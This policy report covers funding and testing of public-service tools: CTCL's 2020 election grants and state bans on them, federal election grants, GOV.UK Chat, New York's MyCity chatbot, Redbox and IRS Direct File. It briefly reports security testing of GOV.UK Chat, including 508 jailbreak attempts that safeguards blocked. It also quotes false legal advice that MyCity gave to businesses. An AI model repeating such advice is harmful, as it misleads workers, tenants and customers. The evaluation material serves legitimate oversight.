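The Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL) gave a grant to every eligible election office that applied. Its *Final Report on 2020 COVID-19 Response Grant Program and CTCL 990s* (2021) puts the total at nearly $350 million, for nearly 2,500 offices in 47 states. CTCL's tax return shows $332 million paid out in the year to January 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *Center for Tech and Civic Life's (CTCL) grants to election agencies, 2020*. The smallest grants were $5,000, and the largest, to New York City,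 was just over $19 million. More than half of the grants went to offices with fewer than 25,000 registered voters.

The median county that received a grant got about 81 cents per adult resident, roughly a tenth of what a local government normally spends on elections. Some counties got far more. Chester County, Pennsylvania, received $2.5 million, more than its 2020 budget for voting services (Michigan Public, 2020).

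Offices spent the money on temporary staff, hazard pay, masks, tents and machines for handling postal ballots. In Wisconsin, they spent about 40% on staff and another 40% on equipment. One small town bought three ballot scanners to replace hand-cranked ballot boxes from the early 1900s, including a box held together with duct tape.

Most of the evidence that the grants improved elections comes from officials who received the money. In the Center for Tech and Civic Life's *Election Officials Made Democracy Happen in 2020* (2021), one clerk called that November's election the best of the 53 they had worked on. Such accounts help show what offices lacked, but they don't measure whether offices made fewer mistakes.

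The couple described their gift as a one-time response to the pandemic and do not appear to have repeated it. CTCL later found other donors for a rural grant programme, which gave 358 offices $3.7 million, about 1% of the 2020 total.

### Did the grants help Democrats?

Critics suspected that the grants were meant to raise turnout in Democratic areas, which did apply more often. In *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?*, Lal and Thompson (2024) found that about 65% of counties where Hillary Clinton had won three-quarters of the two-party vote in 2016 received a grant, compared with about 30% of counties where Donald Trump had done equally well.

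Since long before 2020, Democrats had been losing ground more slowly in the counties that later received grants than in other counties. The funded counties would probably have looked more Democratic in 2020 even without the money, so a simple comparison with the others would mislead. Lal and Thompson weighted the counties without grants so that their weighted average closely followed the funded counties' results in earlier elections, then compared the two groups in 2020. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the grants had arrived in 2016 and correctly found no significant effect.

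Their preferred estimate was that a grant raised the Democratic share of the vote by 0.03 percentage points, or three votes in 10,000. They could rule out an effect above about 0.25 points. Any effect on turnout was also too small to detect. They concluded that the grants were probably too small to have changed the result of the presidential election.

*Finger on the Scale* (2021), a report by the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, a conservative legal group, found instead that turnout for Joe Biden rose significantly in the parts of Wisconsin that received grants, while turnout for Trump did not. Lal and Thompson left Wisconsin out of their main analysis because towns run elections there, but their separate analysis of its towns and cities again found no substantial effect. Lal and Thompson's result is more convincing because they corrected for earlier trends. They have no comparable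 analysis for Michigan, another swing state where local governments below the county run elections.

### What the state bans cover

By August 2025, at least 29 states had banned or restricted private money for elections, according to a legal survey by Tan, Yoder and colleagues (2025). The survey comes from the Center for Election Innovation & Research, which distributed some of the private grants in 2020. In 2022, by contrast, Michigan voters protected local governments' right to accept private funding.

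The narrowest bans cover only money. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2025) repeats the state's rule that no election official may "knowingly accept or expend any moneys, directly or indirectly, from any person" to run an election, unless state law or an appropriation allows it. Breaking the rule is a felony. Other states also ban gifts of property, services or anything of value, usually with exceptions for polling places or poll workers' food.

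The survey's summaries of these laws don't mention software or AI, so whether a law covers a donated AI assistant depends on more general wording. The table gives a plain reading of the summaries, but a court might read the laws differently.

| State | What the ban covers | Could an office accept a free AI assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Money | Probably |
| Wisconsin | Money and equipment | Only if software isn't "equipment" |
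| Montana | Money, property and personal services, but not services provided at no cost | Possibly, as a free service |
| North Dakota | Private donations, except non-monetary ones that aren't used to handle or count ballots | Probably, for answering voters' questions |
| Texas | Gifts worth $1,000 or more | Only with state leaders' consent |
| Mississippi | Money, property and personal services, including for voter education | Probably not, if software is "property" |
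| Georgia | Money, services and anything else of value | Probably not |

Unusual rules in two states could affect AI projects. Ohio bars officials from collaborating with private organisations on election matters such as voter education, which might rule out a joint project even if the election office received no money. Indiana bars local governments from joining a programme run by an organisation that has directly financed elections, so a nonprofit's past grants could prevent them from joining a free service it offers later.

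The bans also make it unclear whether election offices can accept gifts meant to improve security. In Arkansas, where the ban covers state officials and "anything of value", an official would need legal advice before accepting OpenAI's offer of free access to its models for finding security flaws. Voters using ChatGPT on their own phones don't raise this problem, because the election office accepts nothing.

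### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the bans think elections must be neutral and also look neutral. Rick Esenberg, president of the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, argued that private funding "creates an appearance of impropriety", according to Ballotpedia's *Laws governing the private funding of elections*. This objection applies whether or not the grants changed any votes. Opposition to private money can also cross party lines. Walter (2024), who heads the conservative Capital Research Center, told Congress that Virginia's Senate had opposed it unanimously.

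The argument against private grants is stronger for AI than for most of what election offices bought in 2020. A federal judge who rejected a challenge to the grants in Texas saw no way to tell "partisan hand sanitizer from the impartial". An AI assistant is different because its maker influences what voters read, and a company that donates one may also have an interest in who wins.

Opponents answer that the bans took money from underfunded offices without replacing it. Tan and colleagues found that only a few of the states with restrictions had provided other funding. Pennsylvania, for example, created a grant programme for counties in the same law as its ban. Elsewhere, poor counties still have to rely heavily on their own taxes, and their voters may get fewer polling places and worse information.

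Rules on how offices receive gifts could deal with much of the concern about neutrality. The Wisconsin institute itself proposed in 2021 that the state distribute any grants equally per person, although it later supported a complete ban. Texas lets its secretary of state accept donations for elections if they are shared fairly across the state. For AI, a state could also require someone independent of the donor to test the product. A complete ban is simpler to enforce, but hard to justify unless the legislature also pays for what offices need.

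### Federal grants since 2002

Congress created a grant programme for election administration in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, after the disputed presidential election of 2000. It never designed the programme as a regular source of income, and Hovland (2026), a member of the Election Assistance Commission, told Congress that federal money had covered less than 5% of the cost of elections since 2002. Congress funded the programme again after foreign interference in the 2016 election, and the Congressional Research Service's *Election Security* (2026) lists the grants made since that election.

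| Fiscal year | General election grants to states and territories |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $380 million |
| 2019 | None |
| 2020 | $425 million, plus $400 million for the pandemic |
| 2021 | None |
| 2022 | $75 million |
| 2023 | $75 million |
| 2024 | $55 million |
| 2025 | $15 million |
| 2026 | $45 million |

The 2026 grant was larger than both the $15 million the House first proposed and the $25 million the Senate first proposed, according to the Center for Tech and Civic Life's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CTCL, which now campaigns for public funding, credits lobbying by local election officials for the increase. The grant is still far below the $400 million a year that CTCL's allies want, and it is less than 2% of the estimated cost of replacing the country's voting equipment.

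Most states received about $819,000 for 2026 and had to add 20% from their own funds, according to States Newsroom's *Congress weighs cuts to states’ already ‘insufficient’ election security dollars* (2026). Testing an AI assistant to a standard of 1 error in 1,000, with six rounds of marking a year at $10,000 each, would take about 7% of even this reduced grant. The testing would probably qualify, since Congress allows spending on better election technology. But it would compete for the money with cybersecurity and old voting machines, and a state couldn't promise to pay for it the following year.

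By March 2025 states had spent only about $700 million of the more than $1.07 billion available to them since 2018, including interest. It is reasonable to ask why they need more. Some states save their grants for several years to afford a large purchase, and Louisiana had spent nothing because it was planning to replace its whole system. Saving makes sense when states don't know how large the next grant will be, but it works better for buying machines than for funding services that need money every year.

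Matching rules can also keep money from reaching election offices. Kansas's secretary of state, Scott Schwab, told Congress that he had accepted federal grants, but state legislators then wouldn't approve the matching funds. He said, "Just don't give me any more money." In 2025 Kansas legislators overrode the governor's veto to bar officials from using federal election money without the legislature's approval, except for election security. A Kansas election office may therefore need the legislature's permission to pay for a voter assistant with either donated or federal money.

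### Cuts to shared services

Some federal money paid for services that all election offices could share. In 2018 the nonprofit Center for Internet Security launched a centre that warned election officials about cyberattacks, bomb threats and other dangers, and trained them to respond. The warnings were close to a public good. Federal funding kept the centre's services free or cheap, according to Governing.

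In March 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ended about $10 million a year in funding for the election information-sharing centre and a sister centre that serves state and local governments. The sister centre kept other federal funding for a time (Nextgov, *What's next for cybersecurity, election info sharing?*, 2025). The Center for Internet Security stopped supporting the election centre (Livesay, *CISA provides update on elimination of election info-sharing group*, 2025). The election centre had lasted seven years, and thousands of offices had used these services, but it depended on one federal agency and no other funder was ready to take over.

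Congress also cut the Election Assistance Commission's budget by 14%, from $27.72 million in 2025 to $23.86 million in 2026, according to figures Hovland gave at the commission's *US EAC Board of Advisors 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). The 2026 budget includes $1.5 million that the commission must pass to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanation of the spending law.

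Cuts to the commission's budget directly threaten assurance, because the commission certifies voting equipment. Its technology and field services team has ten people for more than 8,000 election jurisdictions, and further cuts could make certification slower or less thorough. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would reduce the commission's budget to $17 million in 2027 and the grants to $15 million. The House has proposed cutting the grants before and later dropped the proposals, but the commission still has to plan without knowing whether it will lose more than a quarter of its budget.

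### What donors can still pay for

A donor who wants to improve AI for voters can pay the developer instead of the election office. Tusk funded VoteSecure this way, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded work on a secure open-source voting system. The election office can then buy the finished product with public money. Kentucky's ban, for example, exempts lawful contracts for goods and services. A donor-funded developer could charge a low price, although a court might treat a price of one dollar as a disguised gift.

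It is less clear whether the bans cover software that anyone can download. An office that installs it isn't taking a gift meant for that office in particular, but a ban on accepting "anything of value" might still apply. Donors can avoid the question by paying for products that voters use directly, or for a published table of ballot deadlines.

Some states also let donors give through a central official. In West Virginia, the secretary of state manages a state fund for private donations, with the approval of the State Election Commission. Missouri's secretary of state may accept limited donations in even-numbered years, but only if state election funding has fallen since the previous even-numbered year. In the 21 states without a ban, donors can still give to local offices.

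Independent testing is probably the easiest kind of assurance for a donor to fund. A foundation could pay experts to ask a commercial assistant 3,000 questions about Georgia's voting rules and publish the results, without giving anything to a Georgia election office. But if the tests showed an official web page was out of date, the foundation couldn't pay the county's staff to correct it.

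## Government assistants in use: GOV.UK Chat and New York City's MyCity chatbot

A government that runs its own AI assistant can pay people to test the answers and to correct the web pages behind them. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the official website GOV.UK, tested GOV.UK Chat on volunteers for more than two years before offering it to everyone with the government's mobile app. The assistant is still running. New York City opened its MyCity chatbot to the public in autumn 2023, and within months reporters found it telling businesses that illegal practices were allowed. It closed in February 2026.

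### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds official passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. In a reply to a reader of GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the agency's lead data scientist said this method suits a collection of pages that changes daily. When an editor publishes or changes a page, the search index receives the new version, so GDS doesn't need a new model for each new rule.

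The steps below come from the official transparency record, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, and an engineering account, GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

1. A filter looks for personal data such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. A language model sorts the message into a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer.
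3. Another model turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software looks for similar lists among about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages, and gives priority to current and authoritative ones.
4. The language model receives the best passages with their headings, and instructions to use nothing else.
5. A further model checks the draft for unsuitable advice, tone and quality, and the user sees the answer only if it passes.
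6. The reply includes links to the pages used and a reminder to check them.

Each step can introduce a different mistake. If the search finds an outdated page, the model can repeat the outdated information. If the final check is too strict, someone with a reasonable question gets no answer. The check also slows the service, because Chat can't show any of an answer until the model has finished writing it. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

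### How GDS marks the answers

GDS judges Chat on six criteria. Four are whether an answer follows the retrieved pages, addresses the question, is factually correct and includes every necessary detail. The other two are whether Chat performs consistently and whether its answers could damage the government's reputation.

GDS's automated tests measure accuracy as factual precision, the share of Chat's statements that are right, and completeness as factual recall, the share of the ideal answer's facts that Chat includes. If an ideal answer about childcare support contains five facts, and Chat makes four statements, of which three match the ideal answer and one is false, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5.

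For routine tests, GDS has an AI model mark Chat's answers to a set of questions against ideal answers. Content designers and subject experts also read samples of real conversations, and a monitoring system flags live answers for a person to review. GDS doesn't publish its test questions, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

The outside checks concentrated on security. The AI Security Institute, another government body, tried to make Chat produce harmful or inappropriate answers. Users made 508 such attempts, known as jailbreaks, during the two public trials, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped them all. By the rule of three, this suggests that at most about 0.6% of similar attempts would succeed. GDS and other departments were responsible for judging whether answers about tax or benefits were right, so the government was assessing the accuracy of its own service.

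### Three trials and a launch

GDS began by asking colleagues across government to try to break a prototype. It then showed the prototype to a dozen users and increased the number from there.

| Stage | People and questions | How GDS judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, by invitation | 1,000 people invited | Experts marked a sample of answers; 157 people answered a survey | Not accurate enough for GOV.UK; a few answers presented false information as fact |
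| From November 2024, on the web | 10,136 people; 23,838 questions | Reviewers scored 1,084 answers; 576 survey responses | Chat failed to answer some questions because of how users had phrased them |
| Late 2025, in the app | 641 people; 2,670 questions | Experts and automated tools; a review of 1,338 questions within Chat's scope | GDS then reported 90% accuracy |
| March to May 2026, unpublicised launch in the app | Over 7,800 people; over 15,000 questions | Live monitoring | Same performance as in the previous trial, according to GDS |

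The 90% score is up from 76% in GDS's earliest benchmark. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK, and many of the failed answers addressed only part of the question. But one failure in ten is still a hundred times the illustrative standard of 1 in 1,000. The score also doesn't distinguish a missing detail from a false statement that could lead someone to lose a benefit.

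The meaning of the 90% accuracy figure also depends on which questions GDS counts. After the app trial, Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer.

Users' opinions hardly changed as accuracy improved. Nearly 70% found the 2023 version useful and just under 65% were satisfied with it, compared with 73% and 64% for the app version. Only 45 people answered the app survey, so it could easily have missed a modest change. Some people in the first trial also dismissed the warnings about mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name, which is a reason to doubt users' judgement.

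GDS made Chat available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and announced the launch on 14 May in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). In August, GDS still called the tool experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

The official plan in GDS's *GOV.UK app* is for Chat to use, by March 2027, "agentic loops" in which the model takes several steps of its own before it answers. Chat would also show answers while still writing them. GDS will have to redesign and retest some of the safeguards to allow this.

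### Who supplies the model, and who pays

GDS has already changed Chat's model supplier once, from OpenAI to Anthropic, and now runs Anthropic's Claude in its own account on Amazon's cloud. A minister told Parliament that the choice depended on performance, security, data protection and cost, in *Electronic Government* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes GDS. GDS also tried open-source models but chose the model that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. Anthropic supplied advice and engineering support, but GDS's own staff developed the application, so GDS can switch models again without rebuilding everything.

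Anthropic has a larger role in a second project. In January 2026 the government selected it to build and pilot an assistant for job seekers (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*). The project follows an agreement they signed in February 2025. The assistant is meant to guide people through government processes, remember earlier conversations and let users control what it keeps (HTN, 2026, *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant to help people navigate GOV.UK*). Anthropic could be harder to replace here because it is building the application as well as supplying the model.

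Chat's own cost is not public. The government spent about £6.2 million in 2025–26 on designing, building, testing and running the GOV.UK app and related work, according to DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2026). The money came from GDS's general budget. This funding has proved fairly durable, as work on Chat has continued since 2023, through the change of government in 2024. The department hopes Chat will reduce the burden on call centres, some of which take about 100,000 calls a day. It believes Chat could deal with up to half of those calls.

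### What New York bought, and how it tested it

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced the MyCity chatbot together with a plan for the responsible use of AI (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*). The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and answered business owners' questions about city rules.

Building the MyCity chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Its running costs are unclear. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the power of technology companies, told the city council that the financial details of Microsoft's part were also unclear. The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, a city services website on which New York spent more than $100 million in about four years.

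There is little evidence of how the city tested the chatbot before launch. Auditors asked the city's technology office about this for the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The office said it had tested for flaws and sent a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors couldn't tell from the summary whether the testers had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers, or how often they had tested.

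Kevin Kim, the official in charge of small businesses, discussed an airline chatbot that had misled a customer and said the government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time". But a co-founder of Nuvalence, a contractor on the project, recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?", and said they worked through concerns without letting them slow the project down. Both remarks appear in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024).

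### The wrong advice

In March 2024 two nonprofit news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported on their tests of the MyCity chatbot. It had said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires shops to accept it. It also couldn't give the correct minimum wage.

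The people most at risk from these answers were workers, tenants and customers, who might never have used the chatbot. An employer who was told he could keep some of his workers' tips might have been satisfied with the answer. User feedback would therefore miss many such mistakes.

Adams kept the chatbot running and promised to fix it. THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported that the city told users to double-check the answers and not to treat them as legal advice. The city improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025, while the chatbot was still officially a test version, the city extended it from business rules to city services in general, which gave it far more room for error.

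### One chatbot, two accuracy rates

The city later claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that staff had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of recorded prompts, which was smaller than the number of questions people had asked. With all the questions included, the accuracy rate for August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The city had also left out answers that staff had marked "Room for Improvement".

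The two assistants are not necessarily equally good, even though GOV.UK Chat's score of 90% falls within the auditors' range. GDS required answers to meet its full publishing standard, whereas New York's weekly reports missed obvious faults. The August report recorded no inconsistent answers, yet the auditors found them easily. When they asked about business waste, the chatbot first said it had no information, then answered the same question in detail. It failed to help with "kid 5 year old" but succeeded with "5 year old kid", and its answers also changed between "NYC" and "nyc". The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

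The auditors and the city also disagreed about what users thought. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions. Seventy people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while the city said that about 2% of all responses had drawn a complaint. Neither figure measures accuracy, since few people left a rating and those who did may have been the most annoyed.

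Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, faced a $12 billion budget gap and named the chatbot as a possible saving. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, though he admitted that cutting it would barely reduce the gap. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after reading news reports about the chatbot. By 4 February, a little over two years after its launch, the city had taken it down.

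### What newer assistants achieve

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, when GDS ran its first trial on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The app trial used a version of Claude from May 2025, so newer models may now beat Chat's score of 90%. In June 2026, the best commercial assistant also scored about 90% on English-language questions about voting rules. GDS reports that Chat does better than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but it doesn't give their scores.

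Assistants can also help the staff who answer the public. Nava, which builds software for US public agencies, estimates that its own chatbot raised the accuracy of benefits caseworkers' answers by 42% in relative terms, for example from 50 correct answers in 100 to 71. Caseworkers are better placed than most claimants to notice a chatbot's mistakes.

A current model with access to the right city pages would probably avoid many of MyCity's errors. But none of these results is close to one error in 1,000, and governments are offering assistants to much larger audiences. In September 2026 the US federal government launched a chatbot on America.gov, which it wants to make the main portal for federal services (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*).

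### Where the money was missing

The public figures don't fully separate the costs of the model, the application and the evaluation, but they give a rough idea of the proportions.

| Part | GOV.UK Chat | MyCity chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No separate figure | Microsoft's share unclear |
| Application | No separate figure; about £6.2 million for the whole app and related work in 2025–26 | Nearly $600,000 for the foundations |
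| Evaluation | No separate figure; reviews of about 2,400 answers in two trials | No figure; a one-page summary of testing in 2023 |

New York neglected evaluation. If one in ten of the chatbot's answers was wrong, a test of 50 questions would have had a 99.5% chance of exposing at least one mistake, and marking it would have taken about four hours. A thorough test of 3,000 answers, marked by lawyers at $200 an hour, would have cost about $50,000, or a twelfth of what the city spent on the foundations. Correcting the faults would have cost more, but the city would have known about them before business owners did.

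Marking answers also takes much less effort than the user research, automated tests and security work that GDS did for GOV.UK Chat. At five minutes an answer, the reviews in the two public trials would have taken one person about 200 hours, or five weeks. GOV.UK Chat still lacks an independent check of its accuracy. For a modest sum, GDS could pay outside specialists in tax, benefits and immigration to write their own questions, mark the answers and publish the results.

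Paying for evaluation achieves little unless the results can delay a launch. GDS judged the 2023 version of GOV.UK Chat not accurate enough and did not release it to the general public. New York City learned of serious errors in its MyCity chatbot in March 2024 but left it online for almost two more years.

### Redbox and the choice between building and buying

The British government also built Redbox, an assistant that helped civil servants summarise documents and draft briefings, but later gave it up. When the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, created Redbox, departments had no approved language model for sensitive documents, and the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT, according to DSIT's *Redbox*. The incubator paid for the tool from its own budget, a minister said in DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

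More than 6,000 people used Redbox, sending 1.3 million messages. The incubator retired it in 2025 because Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had become widely available in government, according to the incubator's archived page, *Building better government*. Commercial products had caught up with Redbox in about two years. Redbox was useful in the meantime, and some of its developers moved on to GOV.UK Chat, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*.

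The replacement may not be cheap. Neowin reports that the government already had similar tools in its Microsoft packages, but Verdict gives a list price of £277.20 per user a year for Microsoft 365 Copilot, on top of existing subscriptions. The two reports may refer to different versions of Copilot. At the list price, licences for 6,000 Redbox users would cost about £1.7 million a year. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the tax authority planned to have 50,000 licences in 2026. Those would cost £13.9 million a year, more than twice the year's spending on the GOV.UK app and related work, although a buyer of that size can probably negotiate a discount.

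The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox, which it had got running within a month in 2024 using the incubator's code. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department then turned the general chatbot into a set of specialised tools, now called DBT Assist. One tool checks the arguments and evidence in papers for ministers, and another gathers information about companies from internal databases. A general product from Microsoft or Google is less likely to offer these functions.

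These cases suggest that governments should usually buy the model and the general chat window, and build the parts that depend on their own rules and records. For GOV.UK Chat, those parts are the collection of official pages, the search, the safeguards and the tests. These remain useful when GDS changes models, while a general chatbot becomes much less useful once a large company sells a better one.

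A specialised tool can still lose its funding. In 2026 the government also closed Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, and Caddy, which helped advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the minister, Ian Murray, wrote that newer platforms had superseded several of the closed pilots and that staff would focus on fewer, larger projects.

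The data behind such tools may be the safest investment. The incubator has published software that connects existing language models to the parliamentary record, so people can use the record without Parlex. It has also opened Lex, a searchable collection of British law that works with commercial assistants. The government had planned to publish a strategy in March 2026 on when departments should build technology and when they should buy it, but Murray paused it so that staff could renegotiate major technology contracts.

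## IRS Direct File: a public service that worked and was closed

Direct File was tax-filing software, not AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, offered it free in the 2024 and 2025 tax seasons, and a new administration then closed it. It is a good test of whether a government-built service can survive a change of government. GOV.UK Chat survived one in 2024, but unlike Direct File, it didn't threaten the sales of a well-organised industry.

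### Two tax seasons

Direct File asked people about their income and family, filled in their federal tax return and sent it to the IRS. The 2024 pilot was for people with simple tax affairs, such as wages and a little bank interest. In May 2024 the IRS announced that the service would be permanent, and for 2025 it added support for retirement income and more tax credits.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
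| States | 12 | 25 |
| Eligible taxpayers, as estimated at the time | 19 million | 32 million |
| People who signed in | 423,450 | 751,000 |
| Accepted returns | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Surveyed users who rated it excellent or above average | 90% | 94% |

Most of these figures appear in *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Government Executive (2025) reported the second satisfaction score from an internal IRS evaluation. That evaluation became public because a nonprofit, the Center for Taxpayer Rights, obtained it through a freedom of information request, according to Thomson Reuters' *Most Direct File users had positive experience this tax season*.

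The satisfaction scores leave out people who gave up, and most people who signed in never filed. In a small survey, people who had created an account but not filed mentioned the limited range of tax situations Direct File covered, the trouble of setting up the account and their familiarity with other software.

Development of Direct File stopped in mid-March 2025, while people were still filing. In October, the Treasury Department told Congress in its *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) that the IRS would suspend the service, and it was unavailable in 2026.

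### How the IRS got the tax rules right

The team wrote the tax rules as a network of more than 1,000 "facts", called the fact graph. The taxpayer supplies some facts, such as a child's age, and the software works out others, such as whether the child counts towards a credit. IRS lawyers reviewed all the tax-related wording and logic.

Engineers then wrote more than 90 complete tax returns as test cases, covering every type of income, deduction and credit that Direct File handled. They added over 1,600 smaller tests, and the whole set ran automatically before each update. The IRS (2024) reported that these tests stopped every update that would have broken a working calculation.

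Direct File's first users were government employees, and the team watched six of them prepare their returns. *The story of Direct File and tax access reform* (Zucker, 2026), a history by people who worked on the project, reports that some faults at this stage stopped people from filing. The faults did little harm because fewer than ten people were using the software. When the IRS opened Direct File to the public, it set the system to close until the next day if the number of users grew more than tenfold in a day, which never happened.

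IRS staff answered users' questions by live chat and were in touch with the engineers at least daily. In 2025 the IRS added a chatbot for questions about eligibility. Users didn't ask for a person in 68% of more than 16,000 conversations with the chatbot, but that figure doesn't measure whether its answers were right.

In the pilot, known calculation faults affected 26 accepted returns, about 1 in 5,400. That rate is well within the standard of 1 in 1,000 discussed for voter assistants, although it counts only faults the IRS found. The IRS could achieve this with a fairly small set of tests because Direct File asked fixed questions and each set of answers had one correct result.

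### What the auditors found

TIGTA is independent of the IRS, so its audits gave Direct File outside assurance that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy figures lack. TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) found that returns from the pilot were no more likely to contain errors than returns from other software.

For the 2025 season, the federal wages and tax withheld on 31,742 imported wage statements matched the IRS's own copies. By the rule of three, this suggests an error rate below about 1 in 10,000. Another 18,169 statements couldn't be checked because an IRS database hadn't recorded the imported data.

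The audits also found that the IRS rejected 27% of the returns submitted in the pilot, usually because people had entered the wrong figure for last year's income or left out a health insurance form that Direct File didn't yet support. The rate fell to 12% in 2025. People can correct a rejected return and send it again, but their refund arrives later. TIGTA identified 41 checks that could have warned users before they submitted a return, and the IRS had added seven of them by the end of the season.

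Users could lose money even when Direct File calculated their returns correctly, because the pilot didn't cover education credits. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) estimated that 271 users had missed credits worth about $220,000 in total, or roughly $800 each. The IRS declined to write to them because it didn't want to favour Direct File users over other taxpayers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, judged the pilot successful and reported that users found it easier than their previous way of filing. It also warned that expansion could strain customer support. Earlier in 2024, the GAO had criticised the IRS's cost estimates for leaving out start-up costs, according to FedScoop (2024).

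### What each return cost

The cost per return depends heavily on what one counts.

| Season | Costs included | Total | Per accepted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Operations only, such as customer service | $2.4m | $17 |
| 2024 | All spending that the IRS reported | $24.6m | $175 |
| 2024 | The same, plus borrowed staff | $31.8m | $226 |
| 2024 | The same, plus TIGTA's estimate for identity checks | $33.4m | $237 |
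| 2025 | IRS spending from October 2024 to May 2025 | $16.2m | $55 |
| 2025 | IRS spending for the whole filing season | $41m | $138 |

All of these totals leave out some help from other parts of the IRS. The two figures for 2025 differ mainly because they cover different periods. *Direct File Facts*, from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an opponent of Direct File, calculated $814 per return for the pilot by dividing a $114 million budget by the number of returns, but the government spent less than a third of that budget.

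The Treasury contrasted the $138 with the IRS's 2023 estimate of $9 to $16 per return. That estimate assumed between 5 million and 25 million users. For the version of the service with the wider scope, the IRS's figures closely fit the formula

annual cost = $35.2 million + $8.55 × number of returns

With 296,531 returns, the formula gives a total of $37.7 million, or $127 per return. The IRS was therefore nearly right about the cost of running the service, but far fewer people used it than the agency had assumed.

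Direct File would have needed about 1.1 million returns a year to save users as much in fees as it cost. This is based on the Treasury's estimate that the pilot's users saved $5.6 million in fees, or about $40 per return, and it leaves aside any time they saved or benefits they newly claimed. *Direct File usage and cost levels* (Zucker and Given, 2026) argues that the service was already worthwhile in 2025, because Americans spend about $160 on average to file a return. That comparison is too generous, since the average includes complicated returns and Direct File accepted only simple ones.

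To break even, Direct File needed about 3.5% of eligible taxpayers to use it, and only 0.9% did. Its former deputy head, Merici Vinton, said it was "killed before hitting scale", according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025). Zucker and Given project that it could have handled 9.3 million returns in 2028 at $12 each, but this assumes that 12% of eligible taxpayers would have used it, so breaking even was a much more realistic goal.

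The new administration also made the 2025 figures worse. Before the 2024 election, the team expected 900,000 to 3.7 million users. The IRS then largely abandoned its plans to promote the service, and in February 2025 news outlets reported that it had already closed.

### The argument over private free filing

Opponents said taxpayers didn't need Direct File because they already had Free File, a partnership in which tax software companies let people on low and middle incomes file for free. Free File began in 2003, covers about 98 million taxpayers and costs the government very little. In *A better way forward on tax filing*, NTUF, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, called Direct File costly, duplicative and unpopular. Jason Smith, the Republican who chaired the House committee on taxation, also objected to making the IRS "the tax preparer, filer, and auditor", according to Accounting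 Today's *IRS ends Direct File program*.

Supporters replied that Free File had failed most of the people it was meant for. Only 2.8% of those eligible used it in 2025. TIGTA found that in 2019 about 14 million eligible people had paid companies in the programme to file, and an estimated 9 million of them didn't know about Free File or how to reach it. Some companies had hidden their Free File pages from search engines. But another 20 million eligible people filed free with the same companies outside the programme, so not everyone who didn't use Free File paid to file.

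Both services had few users, but Free File had been running for more than 20 years and Direct File for two. The Treasury argued that taxpayers had little interest in a government tool, citing a 2023 survey by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. When offered free software for a simple return, 52% of respondents chose a government service, with 15% choosing Direct File and 37% wanting the IRS to prepare the return for them. The other 48% preferred to keep their current product. When asked about a complicated return for which their current software cost $80, 70% chose Direct File.

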